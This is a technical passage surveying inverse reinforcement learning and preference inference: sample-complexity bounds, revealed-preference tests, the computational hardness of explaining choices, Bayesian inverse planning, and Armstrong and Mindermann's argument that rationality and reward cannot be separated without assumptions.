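Small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small errors in the feasible set, but they can cause large ones if the learner restricts the form of the reward. Suppose Ana always books a tour that goes to the lake with probability 0.501 and otherwise to the castle, rather than one that goes to each with probability 0.5. If her reward depends only on where she ends up, she must like the lake at least as much as the castle. A learner that estimates the first tour's probability as 0.499 will conclude that she likes the castle at least as much as the lake. Metelli and colleagues show that the true and estimated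 feasible sets are then at least 1 apart, however small the estimation error. The problem disappears if the reward may also depend on the action, because Ana might then choose the first tour for another reason, such as liking its bus.

### Where the lower bound comes from

Metelli and colleagues prove that for any method that meets the PAC requirement, some problem requires an expected number of samples of at least

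$$\frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{S}{5}\right).$$

Without the constants, the two terms are $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ and $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second term is $8 \times 10^{10}$.

The constants make a large difference in this example. With them included, the lower bound for $\delta = 0.01$ is about 17 million samples. Metelli and colleagues also analyse a simple method that samples every action equally often in every state and at every step. Its upper bound matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors, but is about 8 trillion samples in this example.

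The proof uses two kinds of hard problem. In the first, Ana is at a station with ten days of holiday left, and she always takes the bus. Every vehicle, except possibly the ferry, goes to the lake or the castle with equal probability, and she stays where it takes her for the rest of the holiday. The ferry may instead go to the castle with probability $1/2 + \eta$.

Suppose each day is worth 1 at the lake and −1 at the castle. If the ferry is the exception, taking it lowers her expected return by $20\eta$, so she could still choose the bus even if she enjoyed the ferry ride itself more by $20\eta$. If the ferry is like the rest, a reward function with that preference doesn't fit her behaviour, and the nearest one that does is $10\eta$ away. With $\eta = 0.02$, the two feasible sets are at least 0.2 apart, so any single estimate is at least 0.1 from one of them. To get closer than that, the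 learner has to tell a 50% chance from a 52% chance, which takes on the order of $1/\eta^2 = 2{,}500$ ferry rides.

A small change in the odds affects all the remaining days, so in general $\eta$ is of order $\varepsilon/H$, which gives the factor $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. The exception could be any action in any state at any step, which gives the factor $SAH$, and the required confidence adds $\log(1/\delta)$. If the odds cannot change from step to step, the combined $H^3$ falls to $H^2$.

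In the second kind of problem, an action can lead to about $S$ different states, each with probability slightly above or below $1/S$. The number of possible patterns of above and below is exponential in $S$, and different patterns give different feasible sets. Identifying the pattern takes order $S$ bits, so $S$ replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ in the second term.

### Samples of the world and observations of a person

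The billions of samples in this bound come from a simulator, not from questions to Ana. The theorem assumes that the learner already knows her policy and can use the simulator to try any action in any state and see what happens. Many of the samples are of actions she never takes, such as riding the ferry, because watching her ride the bus would not reveal the ferry's odds.

Learning her policy takes far fewer observations. If she always takes the same action in a given situation, the learner has to see her choice once for each state and step, or 2,000 times in the example. If she sometimes varies, it has to see every action she uses. An action that she takes 10% of the time goes unseen in 44 observations with a probability of about 1%. Metelli and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

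$$\frac{SH\log(1/\delta)}{\log\frac{1}{1-\pi_{\min}}},$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which she takes any action she uses. As $\pi_{\min}$ approaches zero, the number of observations becomes infinite. How often she takes each action doesn't otherwise matter, because an optimal agent varies only between actions that are equally good.

Even 2,000 observations are a lot to collect from one person, particularly as many of the states may be ones she would seldom visit.

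### Comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner knows the reward and looks for a good policy. It needs only the average value of the next state to evaluate an action, and it can estimate this one average accurately without learning the probability of each next state. An inverse reinforcement learner estimating the feasible set has to get this average right for every possible $V$ at once. It therefore needs the full distribution over next states, which accounts for the extra factor of $S$.

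The same factor appears in *reward-free exploration*, in which an agent explores first and learns only afterwards which reward to maximise. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves a lower bound of order $H^3SA(S + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for this problem, the same formula as for inverse reinforcement learning. Much of the data in inverse reinforcement learning is therefore needed to learn the environment well enough for any reward, and a learner that already has an accurate model of it does not need that data.

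Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, make the comparison for *offline* learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of recorded episodes and no simulator. Their method needs order

$$\frac{H^4\,S\,C^\star \log\mathcal{N}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. The coverage coefficient $C^\star$ is small if the recordings often include the steps taken by the policy that the learner wants to evaluate. The factor $\log\mathcal{N}$ depends on how many pairs of $V$ and $C$ the learner wants to cover. It is at most of order $S$, up to a logarithm, and for 1,000 candidate pairs it is at most 7. Apart from this factor, the number of episodes is similar to that for ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

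Offline learning requires a weaker measure of error because recordings contain no data on states that nobody visited. Zhao and colleagues pair each true feasible reward with the estimated reward that has the same $V$ and $C$, and compare the values that the two rewards give to the states a chosen policy visits. If the recordings are of the expert and the learner only needs to be accurate on the states she visits, on the order of $H^3S\log\mathcal{N}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, regardless of the number of actions.

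Their method makes the estimates safe for planning by keeping them pessimistic. If the recordings contain only one ferry ride and it happened to go well, the learner could easily overrate the ferry and send Ana there. The method therefore subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward, with larger penalties where data are scarce, so that with high probability no estimate is higher than the true reward. Zhao and colleagues prove that planning with such estimates gives a nearly optimal policy, provided the estimates are also accurate along some nearly optimal policy.

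If the learner can explore and see what the expert would do in each state it reaches, the number of episodes is of order $H^4SA\log\mathcal{N}/\varepsilon^2$, and the guarantee covers every policy. But the theorem applies only when $\varepsilon$ is at most $H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$. In the example with 100 states, that is about $2 \times 10^{-30}$, so the theorem does not apply to an error of 0.1.

### When there are too many states to visit

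Many real problems have far more than 100 states, or infinitely many. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that no efficient method can exist for large state spaces without further assumptions, because the lower bound grows with $S$.

Researchers often assume that the environment is a *linear* Markov decision process, in which the reward and the transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features of each state and action. Lazzati and colleagues show that a learner that doesn't know the expert's policy still needs to observe her at least order $S$ times, even if she always takes the same action in a given state. The feasible set depends on her choice in every state she can reach, and the learner can't use the linear structure to infer her choice in one state from her choices in others.

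If the learner knows the demonstrator's policy, on the order of $H^5d(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of exploration are enough, regardless of the number of states. With $d = 10$ features, $H = 20$ steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about $5 \times 10^{10}$ episodes, ignoring constant factors.

Lazzati and colleagues change the goal so that the learner doesn't need the expert's policy. Their learner takes a proposed reward and estimates how much return the expert loses by following her own policy instead of the best one for that reward. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the learner classifies the reward as compatible with her behaviour. This requires only her average return, which the learner can estimate from recorded episodes without estimating her policy in every state. In linear environments, the number of samples no longer depends on $S$. The learner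 can check any proposed reward, but it does not describe the whole set of compatible rewards.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

The results so far assume the expert is optimal. Also observing suboptimal experts can narrow down the reward further if the learner knows roughly how good they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines one optimal expert with others whose losses have known upper limits.

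Suppose Ana and Ben have the same reward function. Ana chooses the coast, which is optimal, and Ben chooses the mountains. Ana's choice shows only that the coast is at least as good as the mountains. If the learner also knows that Ben's choice loses him at most 0.2 in reward, the difference in reward between the two must be between 0 and 0.2. Ben's behaviour is most informative when he acts differently from Ana but does almost as well. Observing him would add nothing if he always copied her or if the limit on his loss were very high.

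Using Ben's behaviour can require more data, because the limit on how much worse an action can be depends on how often he takes it. If he chooses the mountains one time in ten and loses at most 0.02 on average, the mountains can be worse by at most 0.2. If he chooses them one time in twenty, the limit is 0.4. Poiani and colleagues prove that learning from Ana and the other experts together is at least as hard as learning from Ana alone, and can be much harder if the others take some actions only rarely. When the other experts' losses are small enough, sampling every state and action equally often is optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors.

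*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. The learner is given an upper limit on each demonstrator's loss and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Each new demonstrator can rule out more rewards but never adds any. If the limits are low and some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the policy that is optimal under the true reward, that policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. Kim and colleagues also prove that a varied group can be enough even if none of its members is close to optimal, as long as every seriously wrong reward would put at least one of them over their limit.

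They tested this in a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, using demonstrators who each knew how to use only one portal. They measured error as how far the truly optimal policy's return fell short of the best possible return, with both calculated under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error of a maximum-entropy method barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to frequent actions, including the demonstrators' common mistakes.

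In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on demonstrations of arithmetic with five software tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The learned model preferred the optimal answer to a slightly worse one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

The method depends on the limits the learner assigns to the demonstrators. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and if all the limits are too high, they rule out very little. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits, but their guarantees hold only if the limits are correct. The guarantees also assume exact knowledge of how often each demonstrator visits each state and takes each action, so they do not determine how many demonstrations a learner needs. In the grid, Kim and colleagues used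 100 trajectories per demonstrator.

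## The computing needed to explain what someone did

Even after the assistant has collected all the data on Ana that it will ever have, it still has to compute an explanation, such as a utility function, a reward function or a goal that would have led her to act as she did. This can be quick even with a lot of data, but a small change to the problem, such as allowing for a few mistakes, can make it NP-hard.

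### Purchases that fit a utility function

Economists use *revealed preference theory* to study what purchases show about a buyer's utility. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces the theory to Paul Samuelson. If Ana buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she likes the first at least as much as the other. If the other was cheaper, she must strictly prefer the first, because she could have bought the other and had money left over.

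Say boat trips cost €10 and dinners €20 one year, and Ana spends €50 on one trip and two dinners. Two trips and one dinner would have cost €40. The next year the two prices are the other way round, and she spends €50 on two trips and one dinner, although one trip and two dinners would have cost €40. Each purchase shows that she prefers the bundle she bought to the other one. No utility function fits both, provided that having more is always better. (Without that condition, a utility of zero for everything would fit any purchases.)

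The economist Sydney Afriat published a general test in 1967. Let $p_t$ be the prices at purchase $t$ and $x_t$ the bundle Ana bought. Some utility function fits all the purchases exactly when there are numbers $U_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that, for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,

$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

$U_t$ is the utility of bundle $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is what an extra euro was worth to Ana when she bought it. Another bundle can therefore be better than the one she bought by at most what the extra money it cost was worth to her. In the example, the inequalities are $U_2 \le U_1 - 10\lambda_1$ and $U_1 \le U_2 - 10\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -10(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible. If she had bought the €40 bundle each year, both minus signs would be plus signs, and $U_1 = U_2 = 0$ with $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ would satisfy both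 inequalities.

The inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers, so this is a *linear programme*, which computers can solve in polynomial time. For 100 purchases, it has 200 unknowns and 9,900 inequalities. A faster test looks for circular preferences directly. *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, by Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, gives a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of purchases.

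A solution also gives a utility function that fits the purchases, $u(x) = \min_t\,[U_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t)]$. This function is always concave, so purchases like these can never prove that a buyer's utility isn't concave. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) concludes that learning an arbitrary increasing, concave, piecewise linear utility is as hopeless as learning one with no restrictions. Past purchases may be easy to explain but of little help in predicting future ones.

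Prediction becomes possible with a narrower class of utilities. Beigman and Vohra began this line of research, and Zadimoghaddam and Roth gave efficient methods for linear utilities and for sums of smooth concave functions. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) then showed that, for linear utilities over $d$ goods, predicting purchases with error $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ observed purchases. For ten goods and a 5% error, that is 200 purchases, up to a constant factor.

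### Behaviour that fits a reward function

Ng and Russell's original paper on inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward with a linear programme too. It assumes a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under Ana's policy $\pi$ and $P_a$ the matrix if she took action $a$ everywhere. If the vector $R$ lists the reward in each state, the expected returns from following her policy are $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. Her policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

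$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

in every state. This is the matrix form of the condition $F_{ia}^\top R \ge 0$ that Komanduru and Honorio use.

Suppose Ana can go to the coast or the mountains each day, always chooses the coast, and has a discount rate of 0.9. If $R_c$ and $R_m$ are the rewards for a day in each place, starting at the coast is worth $10R_c$ and starting in the mountains is worth $R_m + 9R_c$. The programme then has a single inequality, $10R_c \ge R_m + 9R_c$, which simplifies to $R_c \ge R_m$.

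With 100 states and 10 actions, Ana could have followed any of $10^{100}$ policies, but the programme needs only 900 inequalities. Comparing her action in each state with the nine alternatives is enough, because if any other policy were better than hers, changing her action in just one state would also be an improvement. The programme doesn't have to search for a good policy, since Ana's is part of the data.

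To avoid a reward of zero, Ng and Russell limit the size of rewards, penalise large ones, and look for those that make Ana's actions better than the next-best ones by as much as possible. The problem is still a linear programme.

### Choices that contradict one another

If Ana's purchases contain contradictions, the assistant can look for the utility function that comes closest to explaining them. How hard this is depends on what "closest" means.

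One measure, *Afriat's efficiency index*, is based on wasted money. Under this measure, choosing one bundle over another counts as a preference only if the rejected bundle was cheaper by more than a certain percentage. In the example with boat trips and dinners, the rejected bundle cost 80% of what Ana spent each time, so the contradiction disappears if the assistant allows her to waste 20% of her money. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues give an exact polynomial-time algorithm for this index in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*.

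The *Houtman–Maks index* is the largest number of purchases that a single utility function can explain. Cherchye and colleagues prove that computing it is NP-hard by a reduction from the *independent set* problem, which is equivalent to finding the largest group of activities in which no two clash.

A simple version of such a reduction uses one good and one purchase for each activity. In purchase $i$, Ana buys a unit of good $i$ for €2, when the goods for activities that clash with activity $i$ cost €1 and all the others cost €3. If two activities clash, their purchases contradict each other, because each time she passed over the other good when it was cheaper. If they don't clash, the other good was too expensive both times, so we can't infer from these purchases how she compares the two. A set of purchases is consistent exactly when no two of the corresponding activities clash, so a fast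 algorithm for finding the largest consistent subset would also find the largest clash-free group.

Cherchye and colleagues show that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction, however small, of the size of the largest consistent subset. But the problem can be easy if Ana is nearly consistent. When all contradictions are between pairs of purchases and she made at most $k$ mistakes, the assistant can use the same branching search as for dropping $k$ clashing activities. For the general case, Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, gave an exact search method that may take exponential time. Demuynck and Rehbeck (2021), in *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming*, use general-purpose optimisation software instead.

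Another approach assumes that Ana made no mistakes but ranked her options in more than one way. Suppose she picks the coast when she can choose between the coast, the mountains and the city, but picks the mountains when the city isn't available. No single ranking explains both choices, but two rankings do, if she used a different one each time. Economists call these rankings *rationales*.

With enough rationales, each a preference ordering over the options, the assistant can explain any set of choices. For 20 holidays, it needs at most 20 orderings, each ranking a different holiday first. An explanation is therefore informative only if it uses few rationales. Apesteguia and Ballester (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, show that finding a single ordering is easy if the data cover every possible set of options and the choices are consistent. In general, however,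 finding the smallest collection of rationales is intractable. Demuynck (2011), in *The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior*, proves that even deciding whether two rationales are enough is NP-complete.

The problem is hard because the assistant isn't told which rationale Ana used for which choice. With that information, it could check each group of choices quickly. But there are about 550 billion ways to split 40 choices into two groups.

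### Games with unknown structure

When several people affect one another, the assistant has to explain all their actions together. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) assumes that the observed behaviour is an equilibrium, so nobody could gain on average by switching to another action. Each possible switch gives a linear inequality in the unknown utilities.

The number of utilities could be enormous. If 30 drivers each choose between two routes, there are over a billion possible outcomes. But a driver's delay depends only on which roads they take and how many others use them, so with 50 roads, 1,500 numbers are enough. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that for many games with such structure, a linear programme of polynomial size finds utilities that fit the players' behaviour.

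Explaining an equilibrium can be easier than finding one. Computing a Nash equilibrium, in which each player independently does their best given what the others do, is believed to be intractable even for two players. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding utilities that explain an observed Nash equilibrium, including in many games that unfold over a series of states. The algorithm alternates between looking for the changes of strategy that would gain players the most and adjusting the utilities to make those gains smaller. As with Ng and Russell's linear programme, the behaviour is given, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute it.

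Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the structure of the game is unknown as well. Their proof reduces 3-SAT to this problem, and a series of dinners can illustrate it. Each evening, one of three guests sits beside Ana. The records show whether each guest drank red or white wine, but not which guest sat beside her.

A guest's taste in wine may depend on whether they sit beside Ana. The records include evenings when each guest was certainly sitting elsewhere, and on those evenings they drank red at least once and white at least once. Each guest must therefore be indifferent between red and white when sitting elsewhere. The proof also requires that everyone cares about wine in some situation, so each guest must prefer one colour when sitting beside Ana. To explain the records, the assistant has to choose a neighbour for Ana each evening so that nobody drank red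 beside her on one evening and white beside her on another.

This is the same problem as satisfying a logical formula. Each guest is a variable that is true if the guest prefers red and false if they prefer white. Each evening is a clause with three parts. If the candidates were Ben with red, Carla with white and Dev with red, the clause is "Ben or not Carla or Dev". Choosing a neighbour means choosing which part of the clause to make true. With three candidates on each of 40 evenings, there are about $10^{19}$ seating plans. If the assistant knew the seating plan, it would only have to check that each guest always drank the same colour beside Ana.

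### Inverse planning

Often the assistant sees only a few of Ana's actions and wants to know what she is trying to do. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), propose that people answer such questions by assuming that others plan approximately rationally and applying Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal}).$$

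Suppose Ana is equally likely to want the ferry or lunch. She would walk towards the harbour 80% of the time if she wanted the ferry and 20% of the time if she wanted lunch. If she walks that way, the probability that she wants the ferry is 80%.

To work out the 80% and the 20%, the assistant has to know what Ana would do if she had each goal. That means solving a planning problem for every candidate goal, so inferring goals can be as hard as planning. Suppose Ana books a cooking class, and the assistant wonders whether she is trying to fit in ten activities that don't clash. The booking makes sense for that goal only if the class belongs to some clash-free group of ten, and checking this is the clique problem again.

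The repeated planning takes time even in small worlds. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, inferred rewards from 20 paths of 20 steps on a grid of 100 squares. Half the paths came from one kind of demonstrator and half from another, and the program had to infer how many kinds there were. For each new reward it tested, it had to plan again for the whole grid. It sorted all the paths correctly in 134 seconds. Dividing a shorter run among eight workers made it 4.8 times as fast, but the program merged the workers' results badly, which lowered the sorting score from 0.80 to 0.14 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

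Planning time is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states can be exponential in the length of their description. A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion states, which is too many both for planning and for Ng and Russell's linear programme.

### Several goals at once

Goal inference can be NP-hard even if planning takes no computation. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) assumes that the observer already knows how likely each action is for any combination of goals. Inference is then fast if the person pursues one goal at a time, even if the goal can change or has subgoals. But it is NP-hard if the person may have several goals at once, in which case the number of possible combinations doubles with each candidate goal.

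Blokpoel's proof is another reduction from 3-SAT. Each variable becomes a goal that Ana may or may not have, and each clause becomes an action that she takes only if at least one of three conditions holds. For example, she might pack sunscreen only if she wants to swim, wants to hike or doesn't want to visit museums. If the assistant sees her take all the actions, then to explain them it has to find a combination of goals that satisfies every clause.

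*A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) examines which restrictions make the problem fixed-parameter tractable. The table follows the summary of the results in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017).

| What is small | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| Number of goals, and number of options for each goal | Yes |
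| Number of options for each goal, and doubt about the best explanation | Yes |
| Number of goals, number of observed actions, and number of options for each action | No |
| Number of options for each goal, number of observed actions, and number of options for each action | No |

Having few goals is not enough to keep the computation small, because each may have many options. If Ana has three goals with 100 options each, such as where to eat, what to see and whom to visit, there are a million combinations. With six such goals, there are a trillion. The exponent grows with the number of goals, as it did in the search for $k$ activities without a clash.

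Both tractable cases require few options for each goal. Zeppi and Blokpoel examine the theory that shared customs make people easier to understand, and find no known cultural mechanism that would keep the number of options per goal small.

Ana could try to make her goals obvious. *Intentional communication* (van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2011) studies people who act partly to send a message and partly for other reasons. Suppose Ana holds up a ferry timetable both to suggest a trip and to keep the sun out of her eyes. Working out her message is NP-hard in general, even if one interpretation is much more likely than the others, because the assistant has to consider every combination of other goals she might have. The problem becomes tractable if she has few other goals and either has few things to communicate or makes her message unambiguous. Choosing her actions is also NP-hard for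 Ana, because she has to predict how the assistant will interpret each possible sequence of actions.

An approximate answer may be just as hard to find. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that many NP-hard problems are also hard to approximate. Random sampling has produced good approximations in some simulations, but van Rooij and colleagues argue that such methods can't work for all inputs and must depend on special features of the cases tested.

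### People who plan only a little

Ana can't solve NP-hard problems quickly either, so the assistant may not need to solve them to understand her. If she looks only a few steps ahead, the assistant can simulate that limited search instead of finding the best plan. In the cooking class example, it only has to simulate how Ana might look for a clash-free group of ten, perhaps by trying a few dozen combinations. It doesn't have to know whether such a group exists.

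Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, turn this idea into an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). They assume that a person considers a limited number of states, acts on the most promising partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The number of states varies at random and averages about 40 with the settings used in their main tests.

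SIPS keeps several guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When the person acts, SIPS gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the result. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it or departs from it, so it doesn't have to compute a complete plan for every goal in advance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with a standard method that computes a full policy for every goal and assumes Boltzmann errors. In one test, a person moves through a maze to collect one of three gems and can use each key only once. Other tests involve a taxi, stacks of lettered blocks and attacks on computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the observations, and its average computing time per step.

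| Test | Goals | States | Correct: SIPS | Correct: standard | Seconds: SIPS | Seconds: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Maze | 3 | About $10^5$ | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Blocks | 5 | About $10^5$ | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Servers | 20 | About $10^{30}$ | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

The standard method was better and faster in the smallest world, where it could plan fully. In the maze and the server test, it did no better than chance because its planning was still unfinished after 250,000 updates. A version that knew in advance which states the person would visit scored 80%, 96% and 100% in the three larger tests. So SIPS's advantage in those tests was mainly that it needed less planning.

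Some of the test data came from the same model of planning that SIPS assumes, which makes the goals easier to infer. With data from five human participants, SIPS identified 79% of goals in the maze and 73% with the blocks. An observer that assumes the wrong kind of planning can do much worse. In one test with blocks, SIPS's accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when it assumed a better way of judging progress than the simulated person used.

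SIPS can also infer the goal of someone who fails to reach it, such as a person in the maze who uses their only key on the nearest door and then can't get to the blue gem. In a pilot study, eight people guessed the goals behind ten paths, six of which involved detours or failures. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the version of the standard method that knew the path in advance.

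### Goals that nobody has listed

SIPS needs a list of possible goals. Scoring all $G$ goals on the list takes on the order of $GBT$ steps, where $B$ is the planning budget in search steps and $T$ is the number of observed actions. This is linear in $G$, but $G$ can grow exponentially with the number of individual goals if the list includes their combinations.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, let the observer come up with possible goals while watching someone act. They tested the idea with a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. If the blocks already spell "ink", an obvious guess is "pink". But if the person then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because they would have to remove the T to use the P.

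The algorithm works in the same two stages. It first uses a simple statistical model of English spelling to generate words that would complete the letters stacked so far. It then uses inverse planning to check whether someone aiming for each word would have made the observed moves, and keeps only a few of the best candidates. With 800 possible words, ten moves and a budget of 100 search steps per word per move, scoring every word takes 800,000 steps. Generating two new words after each move and keeping two takes at most about 13,000 steps, even though the algorithm checks each new word against all the earlier moves.

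Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people, who each played eight of 16 rounds and could add or remove guesses as they watched. Each round had between 145 and 807 possible English words. The researchers measured how much the distribution of people's guesses overlapped with each model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new algorithm scored 0.33 to 0.36 and matched people best when it kept only two candidates. Scoring every word gave 0.31, and suggesting words without inverse planning gave 0.30 to 0.32. When the participants were split randomly in half, the two halves' guesses had an overlap of 0.44.

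Results from individual rounds help explain the small differences between models. When the obvious word no longer made sense, people and the new algorithm were considerably more accurate than the model that only completed words. When early moves were misleading, people stuck with their first guesses longer than the algorithm did when it kept many candidates.

The method depends on good suggestions, since inverse planning can't select a goal that the first stage never proposes. With two candidates, the algorithm gave the true word an average probability of 15%. This fell to 12% when the first stage completed any stack that looked like part of a word, instead of concentrating on the latest moves. In this game, the letters already on the table are strong clues to the rest of the word. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that in other settings, language models could help provide similar clues about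 which goals go together.

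## When the person makes mistakes the learner does not know about

Suppose Ana wants to take the morning ferry to an island, but she misreads the timetable and misses it eight mornings out of ten. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann errors with $\beta = 1$ will infer that she prefers staying ashore, by a utility difference of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. More data make it more confident in this wrong conclusion, as the standard error of the estimate falls from 0.79 after 10 mornings to 0.08 after 1,000.

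The Boltzmann model allows for random mistakes. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers in both economics and machine learning assume that people choose rationally, apart from random shocks. But Ana's mistake is systematic, so it doesn't average out.

### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) studies what a learner can infer if it doesn't know how rational the person is. It models a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The learner knows the environment and the person's policy $\pi = p(R)$ perfectly, but has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

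Suppose Ana always chooses the coast over the mountains. At least three kinds of pair explain this:

| Planner | Reward for the coast | Reward for the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 1 | 0 |
| Always takes the worst action | −1 | 0 |
| Goes to the coast whatever the reward is | Any number | Any number |

The first two rows illustrate a general rule. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$. A perfect maximiser of one reward therefore behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of its negative in every environment, so watching Ana in more environments can't distinguish the two.

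The third row proves the *no-free-lunch* result. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy. Ana's behaviour therefore rules out no rewards when the learner doesn't know how rational she is, though it ruled out some when the learner did.

This makes it impossible to guarantee good decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy, there is a reward function under which the assistant's regret is at least half the maximum possible. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the assistant books the coast. Its regret could be 2, because Ana's reward might be −1 for the coast and 1 for the mountains. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected regret to 1, and no other method can guarantee less.

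A learner could hope to do better on average by using Bayes' rule. For that, it has to know how likely the behaviour is under each reward:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

This requires a prior probability $P(p)$ for each planner, which the data can't provide. All pairs that fit the behaviour predict it equally well, so if one starts out twice as likely as another, it stays twice as likely however long the assistant watches.

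### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They argue that the simplest pairs include some that are useless for learning what a person wants.

They construct three such pairs from the policy itself:

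- a planner that always follows $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

All three pairs require little more than a program for $\pi$. Suppose the shortest program for Ana's behaviour has a million bits, and turning it into any of these pairs takes at most 100 more. No pair can be much shorter than a million bits, because applying its planner to its reward produces her behaviour. The three useless pairs are therefore close to the minimum length.

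The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which simple steps such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign take few bits. Someone could design a language that encodes the true pair as a single symbol, but only if they already knew the pair.

The last step is to argue that the true pair is much more complex than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and give three reasons:

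1. The true pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
2. Judgements about what counts as a mistake differ between cultures, between people, and even for one person at different times. A particular set of judgements therefore seems to contain information that the behaviour doesn't.
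3. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that derives people's preferences from their behaviour, without success.

These reasons are not conclusive. If Ana's brain works by applying a planner to a reward, the true pair could be very complex and still be the shortest program for her behaviour. The details of her biases would add no extra length, because the program already needs them to produce her behaviour. The laws of physics are also complex and not fully known, but few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide to finding them.

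Even if this objection is right, simplicity may not distinguish the true pair from its negative. Reversing both signs takes only a few bits, and which version is shorter may depend on whether the language has a shorter command for maximising than for minimising.

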